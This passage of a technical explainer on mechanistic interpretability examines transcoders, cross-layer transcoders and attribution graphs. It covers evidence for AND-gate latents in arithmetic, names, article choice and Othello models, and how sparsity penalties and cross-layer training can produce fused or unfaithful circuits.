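A dropped gate's output becomes part of the reconstruction error. The transcoder's constant output vector can supply the gate's average output, p times v, but this removes only a share p of the gate's squared error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a similarly small benefit in small networks trained on squared error, which transcoders also use. The networks learned to ignore half the functions, and a constant offset in place of the ignored functions lowered the loss by only about 7%.

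In attribution graphs, the missing output appears as error nodes. These feed into later latents but have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace a computation back past them. Ameisen and colleagues attribute these nodes partly to dictionaries too small to hold a latent for every concept the model might know. In their example, a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace the origin of the latents behind the model's refusal.

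Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, measured as normalised squared error. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7%, although it had three times as many latents and more of them active on each token. These percentages don't show how many gates are missing. Suppose a layer has a million gates with outputs of equal size, and a gate's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. Latents for the 100,000 most common gates would then account for 84% of the squared output, so the error would be only 16% even though nine out of ten gates were missing. Latents for the top 10,000 gates would account for 68%, so each tenfold increase in width would add about 16 percentage points.

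Diminishing returns also appear in practice, though other causes could explain them. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding latents improved their attribution graphs substantially, but by less each time. Lindsey and colleagues scaled transcoders for one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku up to about 10 million latents and saw the improvement level off, although they say poor tuning may be responsible.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 to a million latents and counted how many latents had a close match in a second training run. The number rose only from about 9,800 to 22,000. We would expect this if most of the additional latents went to rare gates of nearly equal value, since chance could then decide which gates get one. But they also found that latents unlike any single neuron stay closer to their random starting weights, so some of the additional latents may not correspond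 to real gates.

The loss also gives more weight to gates with larger outputs, whether or not later layers use them. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder trained on squared error that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. A version trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations used two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, on every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. A transcoder trained on squared error could likewise use many latents for gates with large outputs that hardly matter and leave out a smaller gate that the model depends on.

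Some newer designs might need fewer units because each unit can do more. In Lindsey and colleagues' sparse mixture of linear transforms, and in the similar layers of *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), each unit applies a whole matrix instead of adding one vector, so a single "Michael" unit could map each surname to a different sport. The sparse autoencoder in *PolySAE* (2026) has a decoder that can multiply latents together, and each product is a conjunction.

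## Which conjunction latents have been found in trained models?

The clearest examples of conjunction latents come from models adding small numbers. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and see exactly which problems activate each latent of its cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For a latent that responds to names or topics, researchers have to guess the rule from samples of text.

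### From 36 and 59 to 95

The prompts have the form "calc: 36+59=". For each latent active at the "=" token, Ameisen and colleagues drew an operand plot, a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows how strongly the latent fires on that problem. The plot covers all 10,000 problems, so its pattern shows what the latent responds to among them.

| Kind of latent | Example for 36 + 59 | Pattern on the grid | Problems covered |
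|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | the second number ends in 9 | parallel stripes | 1,000 |
| Lookup table | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | evenly spaced dots | 100 |
| Lookup table, low precision | about 36 plus about 60 | one patch | depends on the precision |
| Sum | the sum ends in 5 | evenly spaced diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| Sum, low precision | the sum is about 92 | one diagonal band | depends on the precision |
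| Sum | the sum ends in 95 | two diagonal lines, for 95 and 195 | 100 |

(The counts assume that each latent follows its label exactly.)

The lookup-table latents are the AND gates. On the prompt 36+59, latents at the number tokens represent each number's last digit and rough size, and attention carries this information to the "=" token, where the computation splits into several paths. On one path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" together activate the lookup-table latent for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". On the others, latents for the rough size of each number activate low-precision lookup-table latents, which lead to "the sum is about 92". A second conjunction then combines the paths. If the estimate is accurate enough to place the sum between 88 and 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

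Because of the parallelogram constraint, no single latent can detect every sum ending in 5 by reading the two digits directly. A sum latent can instead add the outputs of ten lookup-table latents, one for each pair of digits whose sum ends in 5, only one of which fires on any problem. This circuit is an OR of ten ANDs. Ameisen and colleagues found this wiring both in the graph for one prompt and in the weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt and so describe addition in general. In these weights, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup-table latents such as "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8".

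To check that Claude 3.5 Haiku itself works this way, researchers set a group of latents to the negative of their normal activations and fed the result back into the model.

| Latents suppressed on 36 + 59 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 plus 9" lookup table | spreads over a range of about five numbers |
| "the sum ends in 95" | spreads over a wider band |

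In the first case, the tens digit is unchanged, and the last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, the second case should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. A separate result is easier to interpret. Suppressing the "ends in" latents left the latents for the rough size of the sum mostly unchanged, and suppressing the rough-size latents did not affect the last-digit path.

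This agreement is partly built into the method, because the experiment fixes the attention patterns and sets the MLP outputs by hand, which almost guarantees that one latent's effect on the next will match the graph. The effect on the model's answer isn't guaranteed, so the 98 is better evidence. But the interventions cover only one problem, and they suppress latents in groups. The plots and weights cover all 10,000 problems, but they describe the transcoder, not the model. Together, the interventions, plots and weights support separate paths for the last digit and the rough size more strongly than they support any individual gate.

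The 18-layer model has similar families of latents, but they are less precise. It answers 98.6% of these problems correctly, compared with 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The same gate in ordinary text

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "6 plus 9" latent also fires outside written sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it fires where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the model has to predict that it ends at minute 45, since earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It fires in a table of costs where $26,880 rises by $8,970 to a figure that starts with 35. It also fires in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count from 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to get the publication year, 1995.

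In the citation example, replacing the "6 plus 9" latents with "9 plus 9" latents changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup table implies. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" latents also changed the prediction, mostly through the sum latents they feed. Although this is only one citation, it shows that the "6 plus 9" latents are more than a memorised response to a plus sign.

The label may be slightly too narrow, however. Lindsey and colleagues describe the latent as responding to both 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 6. By the parallelogram constraint, it must then also fire on 6 plus 6 or 9 plus 9, unless an earlier nonlinear step prevents this. For example, another latent could fire when both numbers end in 9 and inhibit this one.

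The output of a lookup-table latent can be a final answer or an intermediate result, depending on which other latents are active. On the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the "4 plus 5" latents push towards the answer 9. Together with latents that respond to the type of expression, they also activate later latents that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

These gates would have been easy to miss without the operand plots. Ameisen and colleagues report that when they labelled latents from text samples alone, they mistook a "6 plus 9" latent for a "sum ends in 5" latent, because the next number in the samples ended in 5, as it would for either kind. They also had trouble telling whether a latent responded to only a few inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in the data. Latents for language have no operand plots that could correct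 such mistakes.

### Neurons and helices

Some of this structure is already visible in single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its value on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

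They then compared these neurons with a list of simple patterns, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one pattern. The standard for a match was loose, though, since the problems that activate the neuron most only had to overlap with the problems in the pattern by more than 60%. They conclude that many neurons each apply a rough rule and slightly raise the score of the answers that fit it. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

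Some of their neurons respond to both numbers and promote matching answers directly. Others respond to one number and write information for later neurons to use. These correspond roughly to the sum latents and operand latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoder also shows the lookup-table latents between the two and the connections among all three, so Ameisen and colleagues use the term "graph of heuristics" instead. They attribute the lookup table to the architecture that the model and the CLT share, in which every unit applies a nonlinearity to a sum of its inputs.

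In a third account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models represent a number as a point on a helix. One component grows steadily with the number. The others are circular, and on the circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit sit at the same angle. They argue that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Each unit on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the angle of 5.

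In the model studied most closely, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The main evidence is that this helix, with only 9 parameters, fits the model's internal vectors at some layers better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

Adding angles requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

No linear map can compute these products from the two numbers' separate cosines and sines, so this method depends on the MLP's nonlinearity, as a lookup table does. The two accounts are also compatible because a lookup-table latent can read its inputs from the circles. Suppose each number has equal-sized components with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the encoder reads the first number's components at the angles for 6 and the second number's at the angles for 9. A matching digit adds 1 from each of its three components,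 for a total of 3, and any other digit adds at most 0.5. The pre-activation is therefore 6 when both digits match and at most 3.5 otherwise, so any threshold between those values makes the latent an AND gate.

Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary and note that some of their important latents have operand plots like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But other latents, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles. They also suspect that some of their less important, roughly periodic latents are artefacts of the circular representation. The studies used different models, so comparing their units can't show which description is more accurate.

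### Names, acronyms and citations

Outside arithmetic, nobody can run a latent on every possible input, so the evidence for an AND gate is weaker. One example is the layer-1 latent for the token pair "Michael Jordan". In the graph for the prompt about Jordan's sport, it is grouped with latents for "Michael", latents for other celebrities and latents that respond to several unrelated things. One latent in the group fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Suppressing the whole group had a large effect on the prediction of "basketball", but this doesn't show how much the pair latent contributes.

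In the same graph, the model also seems to add up two sources of evidence without needing a latent that fires only when both are present. The words "plays the sport of" raise the scores of all sports, while the name raises the score of basketball and lowers that of football. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path.

In a transcoder for the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent that appears to combine four conditions. It was one of nine latents that they chose at random and tried to interpret without seeing any text. They traced one strong activation back through the weights to latents for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before the year and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)",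 and the text samples confirmed this.

The latent was chosen at random and the guess was made before looking at the text, so wishful thinking is less likely here than in most examples. But the example doesn't show that all four conditions are necessary. Each condition adds to the pre-activation, so the latent might fire when any three are met. Ruling that out would require tests on text that lacks one condition, such as a semicolon that follows a surname and a year outside brackets.

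The same problem affects latents that promote a particular output. Given the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital" activates latents that promote an acronym starting with D, and "Analytics" activates one that promotes an A in second place. These activate "say DA_" latents, which lead to "say DAG". Judging by its label, "say DA_" is the AND of "D in first place" and "A in second place".

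Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens the "say DA_" latents. An OR gate would show the same effect, so distinguishing it from an AND gate would require testing a title with a D word but no A word, and another with an A word but no D word. Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the answer until the researchers raised the strength of the intervention fivefold. One reason may be that "say _A" is a single latent, while six latents promote the initial D.

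### The capital of Texas

The intervention closest to a truth table for a language example uses a sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has to finish by naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The model correctly writes "Austin". In the graph by Lindsey and colleagues, "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, and "capital" activates latents that promote the name of a capital. Together they activate "say Austin" latents. They suppressed or replaced one input at a time:

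| Change | Model's completion |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" latents, which also weakens Texas | the capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" latents | words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas latents with California latents | Sacramento |

The results match what an AND of "Texas" and "say a capital" would produce. The California latents came from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model combined them with the capital part of the original prompt. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also sometimes worked but required stronger interventions.

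However, these are groups of latents, and the experiment set them to negative multiples of their normal values, which is not the same as removing the input. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model could partly rely on a memorised link between the two cities.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a gate of the form A AND NOT B. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find such a person. Latents that promote this kind of answer are active by default in conversations with a user. Latents for familiar people and topics inhibit them, so the model answers the same question about Michael Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When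 they suppressed those latents on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty.

But activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The other interventions also had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried and calls its published cases "existence proofs". The cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some mechanisms of this kind, but not how common they are.

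### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested one gate over sets of prompts in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. This choice depends on both an article coming next and the noun starting with a vowel sound.

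In the largest model, latents for "accountant" are already active at "is" and feed latents that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen found the noun latents automatically on every prompt and set them to zero where the model had answered correctly. This reduced the probability of "an" on prompts that call for it. Where a model had answered wrongly, multiplying the same latents by five raised the probability of "an" considerably. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and seems to be the models' default. Multiplying random latents didn't help.

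They also considered an explanation that requires no gate. One mechanism might raise the scores of both "a" and "an" whenever an article is due, while the "accountant" latents add a little directly to the score of "an", so that the sum favors the correct article. To test this, they repeated the interventions with all other latents frozen, so that the noun latents could only act on the output directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the latents hurt as often as it helped, so part of the original effect must pass through later latents. In another experiment, activating the noun latents in other contexts often made the models write the noun but seldom an article, as expected if a later step needs both the noun and a context that calls for an article.

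The experiment tests only one grammatical choice, and it doesn't identify a single latent as the gate. The same method worked for choosing between "is" and "are" but was less successful on Spanish articles. The smaller 4B and 8B models often chose the wrong article, although interventions on their noun latents had similar effects. They had far fewer of these latents active when they failed than when they succeeded.

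### Boolean rules in Othello

Latents in a board-game model can be checked against exact facts, as they can with addition. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses a small six-layer model trained on 5.7 million random Othello games on a 6 × 6 board. The model's only input is the list of moves so far, and its top predictions are legal moves 99.62% of the time. Zhang trained a transcoder with 8,192 latents for each MLP layer and described every position with about 700 yes-or-no features, such as "square 8 holds an opponent's piece".

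For each latent, Zhang then fitted a decision tree that predicts from these features whether the latent fires. A tree applies up to ten yes-or-no tests in sequence, so each path through it is a conjunction of test results. The tree's F1 score combines the share of its predicted firings that are correct with the share of actual firings that it predicts, and a perfect tree scores 1.

| Layer | Latents analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
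|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The near-perfect fits are concentrated in the first layer (layer 0). The 70.8% in the last layer is less impressive because most of those trees are too deep for a person to understand. The 58.1% in layer 0 excludes latents that fired on too few of the sampled positions. Including every latent that ever fires lowers the share to 28% (150 of 543).

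A high score means that some Boolean rule predicts the latent, so these percentages don't measure how many latents are AND gates. Many of the simplest rules use only one feature, such as "the current move is square 32". Others look like conjunctions. The rule "the board has at least 28 pieces and fewer than three moves are legal" predicts a layer-1 latent with an F1 of 0.959. The rule "all four corners are occupied and three edges are full" predicts a layer-2 latent with an F1 of 0.993.

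The layer-2 rule could be an accident of the data. In the game that Zhang traced, the latent fires only at the last step, when nearly every square is occupied, so a latent that responded to an almost full board would produce nearly the same tree. One of the layer-0 examples is also doubtful. Its rule is that neither square 27 nor square 22 has come up yet, but Zhang gives the tree a depth of 1, which allows only one test. In the traced game, the latent switches off as soon as square 27 comes up, long before square 22 does. Either square 22 matters only in other games or the latent isn't an AND gate.

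High scores can also hide many errors on rare latents. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of active and inactive positions. Suppose a tree correctly predicts 99% of a latent's firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 1% of the other positions. Its F1 on a balanced sample is 0.99, but if the latent fires on only 1% of positions in real games, half of the tree's predicted firings are wrong. The reported scores could hide such errors if the validation data was balanced too.

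Most transcoders learn to match the MLP layer's output. Zhang instead trained these to preserve the model's final predictions while using few latents. They reduce accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points, but a transcoder trained this way could replace the layer's computation with a different one that leads to the same moves. So the trees show which rules a sparse layer can use to play legally, and the original layer may use others.

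Zhang also ran four interventions on transcoder latents, all in a single game. In the clearest one, he swapped the activations of the layer-0 latents for "the current move is 32" and "the current move is 18". The probability of the move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. Each of these latents responds to a single feature, so this intervention doesn't test conjunctions.

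Only one of the four interventions targeted a latent with a complicated rule. This layer-1 latent combines the history of moves, the state of the board and the pieces just flipped, and its tree has a depth of 8 and an F1 of 0.991. When Zhang switched it off at one step, the total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%. The latent affects the model's choice of move, but at that step it made an illegal move more likely.

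## When does a transcoder show a conjunction that the model does not compute?

A conjunction latent can match the layer on every training example and still represent a gate the layer doesn't have. Training rewards a transcoder for small output error and few active latents, and neither reward depends on which units the layer uses. In the sparse language model that Korznikov and colleagues built, the transcoder reached a normalised squared error of 0.01, yet its decoder vectors only partly matched the real neurons' output weights.

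### What a transcoder gains by fusing two features

Suppose that a layer handles features A and B separately. One neuron computes ReLU(a) and writes a vector u. Another computes ReLU(b) and writes a vector v. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In a million tokens, each feature occurs on 1,000, and both occur together on 600. A transcoder can copy the two neurons, which takes 2,000 latent activations. It can also reproduce the layer's output with three latents:

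| Latent | Activation | Decoder vector | Tokens per million on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | ReLU(a − b) | u | 400 |
| B without A | ReLU(b − a) | v | 400 |
| A AND B | ReLU(a + b − 1) | u + v | 600 |

The output is the same on every token, with 1,400 activations instead of 2,000. If each active latent adds 0.2 to the sparsity penalty, the penalty falls from 400 to 280 per million tokens. This reduction of 120 is three times the benefit of a latent for the real "social security" gate in the earlier example, which used the same penalty per active latent. A transcoder with too few latents could therefore represent a false gate instead of a real one.

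A latent for a real gate lowers the training loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds in sparsity penalty, so the gate's output has to be large enough. The fused latent does not reduce the error. It lowers the loss by the sparsity penalty for one active latent times the frequency of the pair, however small the outputs are.

A fused latent also lowers a penalty on the size of the activations, but by less. To output u + v, where u and v are orthogonal vectors of length 1, two separate latents with decoder vectors u and v need activations that sum to 2. A single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 along u + v needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41). A TopK transcoder has no penalty, but a fused latent frees one of its k places for another latent.

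Comparing outputs on ordinary text would not reveal the false gate. The non-linear excess for the pair is zero in the layer, and also in the transcoder because the fused latent writes exactly u + v. The outputs differ when a and b have intermediate strengths. When both are 0.5, the layer writes 0.5u + 0.5v, but the transcoder writes nothing because all three latents have a pre-activation of zero.

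### Red triangles and absorbed features

Researchers first noticed this incentive in sparse autoencoders. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which red and triangles often occur together, so an autoencoder can use fewer active latents by learning one latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) list this fusion among the main faults of standard autoencoders.

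An early experiment shows that the fault is hard to demonstrate cleanly. For the 2024 forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, researchers trained autoencoders on artificial data in which every input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. The latents mostly pointed along colour-shape pairs. A commenter objected that the pairs were the natural units in the first dataset, since no colour appeared without a shape and both always had the same strength, and one of the researchers agreed.

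A related fault, feature absorption, occurs when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder latent that fires on tokens starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" also writes the "starts with S" direction, so the general latent isn't needed there. This is the three-latent table above for the case where B ("is the word short") never occurs without A ("starts with S"). The general latent has become an A AND NOT B gate, though nothing suggests that the model computes that conjunction.

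Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The autoencoder learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped firing wherever the second feature was present. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. These results may not fully apply to transcoders, because Shabalin and Piotrowski report that absorption does not appear in their transcoders by default.

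Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries fix the problem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In one model, the best single latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that fusion and splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

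Their theory covers only dictionaries in which no small group of decoder vectors is linearly dependent. That excludes a dictionary with u, v and u + v, which a sparsity penalty favours in the example above. Their autoencoders also have a fixed number of active latents, so their loss does not reward using fewer, whereas a sparsity penalty does.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents combine freely instead of fusing. If they did, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In autoencoders for several language models, adding adjectives switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. Fused latents would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model, and autoencoders designed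 to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way.

A fused latent isn't always a mistake, either. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) cites an "Einstein" latent that an earlier study broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person", and notes that Einstein may still warrant its own latent. The model might treat Einstein as a unit.

### A three-way AND from a repeated input

Nobody knows for certain which gates exist in a language model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) avoids this problem by using a function that contains no conjunctions. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, with low confidence in all its claims.

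The model in the note computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on only one input. In the training data, each coordinate was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this model found the right solution by default, with one latent for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

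Olah then made some fraction of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder grew a latent that responds to p and writes p. Its contribution has the form

p · ReLU(c(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With c = 1 and b = 2, this is the three-way AND of Boolean features from the earlier table. Olah calls it a datapoint feature (here, a datapoint latent). The model has no such gate and processes p like any other input.

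A fused latent can also make other latents misleading. Here, the encoder vectors of the latents for the first three coordinates rotated until those latents no longer fired on p. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) is zero on p but still equals x₁ when x₁ is positive and x₂ and x₃ are zero. A researcher who examined this latent would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second and third inputs.

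A false latent of this kind can appear only if the training set contains a repeated input and the loss rewards sparsity. Olah varied both the share of repeated inputs and the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determines whether the latent appears. This is probably because the ordinary solution activates three latents on the repeated input p, while the datapoint latent replaces them with one. The sparsity loss therefore falls by twice the penalty per active latent, multiplied by the share of inputs that are p. When p makes up 5% of the data, the average number of active latents falls by 0.1, which is only just enough to make the datapoint latent worthwhile. The reduction in loss has to outweigh the errors that the rotated latents make on other inputs.

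Olah detects these latents by scoring how much more each one writes along p than to any single coordinate. A latent that writes (1, 1, 1) has a component of √3, or about 1.73, along p and a largest coordinate of 1, so it scores 0.73. A latent that writes only to the first coordinate scores 0. Olah calls the measure crude, and it requires knowing p in advance.

A datapoint latent can accurately reflect the model. Olah thinks it very likely that models memorise some inputs, and a transcoder should then have latents for them. But a datapoint latent looks the same whether the model memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

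### Matching the slopes as well as the output

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which output i changes per unit of change in input j, for very small changes. At p, the model and the datapoint latent (with c = 1) have these slopes for the first three coordinates:

| | Model: x₁ | Model: x₂ | Model: x₃ | Datapoint latent: x₁ | Datapoint latent: x₂ | Datapoint latent: x₃ |
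|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both write (1, 1, 1) at p, so their output error is the same, but their slopes differ in six places. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables of slopes to the training loss. The full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

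Adding this term removed the datapoint latent, because using it no longer reduced the number of active latents needed. Each active latent contributes a table of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The model's table at p has rank three, so a transcoder needs at least three active latents to match it. The coordinate-by-coordinate solution uses exactly three. Even the best single latent would leave a squared difference of 2 from the model's table, compared with 3 for no latent. The fix was not quite complete, because the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

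A transcoder can also satisfy the new term without adopting the right mechanism. It can add latents with large weights and very negative biases, which barely fire but have steep slopes. For example, ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at p but a slope of 100. A penalty on the size of activations is therefore very small for such a latent. Olah recommends a penalty closer to a count of active latents, which would penalise this latent nearly as much as any other, and suggests also penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

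A perfect match may not be desirable, because a transcoder that copied every slope would copy interference between features along with the gate. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for the active feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons do. In the six-feature layer described earlier, for example, neuron ABC is on when A and B are present, so the layer also reacts to small changes in C.

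### Skipping a step with a cross-layer transcoder

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can differ from the model only to a limited extent, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to predict the real output after each nonlinearity. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because its latents can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed for ICML 2026, shows how this can make a CLT unfaithful to the model.

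The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1, which gives 16 possible inputs. The network has two MLP layers. Layer 0 has four neurons, and layer 1 has a single neuron that combines them:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1), one of which fires when a and b differ
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1), one of which fires when c and d differ
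- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which fires only when both pairs differ

They trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever using a layer-1 latent. Eight latents in layer 0 did all the work. Four of them are four-way conjunctions, one for each input on which the answer is yes, such as "a and c are +1, b and d are −1". Each writes the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four fire when one of the XORs is false and set the matching intermediate values to zero. (The researchers had standardised the activations, so zero was not the default output.)

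An attribution graph from this CLT would show a one-step lookup table, but the real network takes two steps. If the layer-1 neuron is removed, the real network no longer gets the right answer. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did recover the second step.

The researchers trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an active latent writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so writing equally strongly to nine layers instead of one triples the penalty rather than multiplying it by nine.

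This argument is plausible, but the toy network only partly supports it. Copying the network's five neurons would need 1.25 active latents on average over the 16 inputs, while the trained CLT used about two. A shortcut with twelve layer-0 latents, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true, would need only 0.75, but training did not produce it. These counts are only a rough guide, because the penalty depends on more than the number of active latents. They suggest that the CLT's route through layer 0 is partly due to how training proceeds, as well as to sparsity.

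In the online discussion of the work, one commenter said they cared about a false circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing values other than +1 and −1. Another asked whether the circuit matters if the reconstruction is perfect. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show people how the model solved the task, and that two different circuits can give the same output on every input, just as two methods of multiplication give the same product.

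Their own network illustrates the reply. The four one-layer units

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

add up to exactly the network's final output, for every value of the inputs between −1 and 1. A one-step circuit made of these units would pass the commenter's test on the final answer over that whole range. It would fail on larger inputs, for example when a − b is 5 and c − d is 0.5. The trained CLT's latents have jumps in their activations, so it might fail sooner.

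### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Real models have no known circuit to compare against, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They trained a CLT and a set of ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, training each jointly across layers with 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the ordinary transcoders, the number was similar in every layer. The researchers would expect this difference if early latents took over work that the model does in later layers, but also if the model really did build some features early and carry them forward, which is the case CLTs are designed to capture.

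With ordinary transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, each layer's latents contributed about the same total amount to the model's top prediction over several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. The two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

Ordinary transcoders and the CLT can explain the same prediction very differently. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", and Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". In the graph from ordinary transcoders, two groups of latents combine to produce the word. One group promotes every form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. In the CLT's graph, the latents that promote "sell" connect mostly to latents in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the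 licence.

In tests on new prompts, the verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Pushing the latents to negative values made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the latents capture something general in the model. But the researchers concede that the model may have memorised this passage, in which case the ordinary transcoders would be showing a step that the model does not compute.

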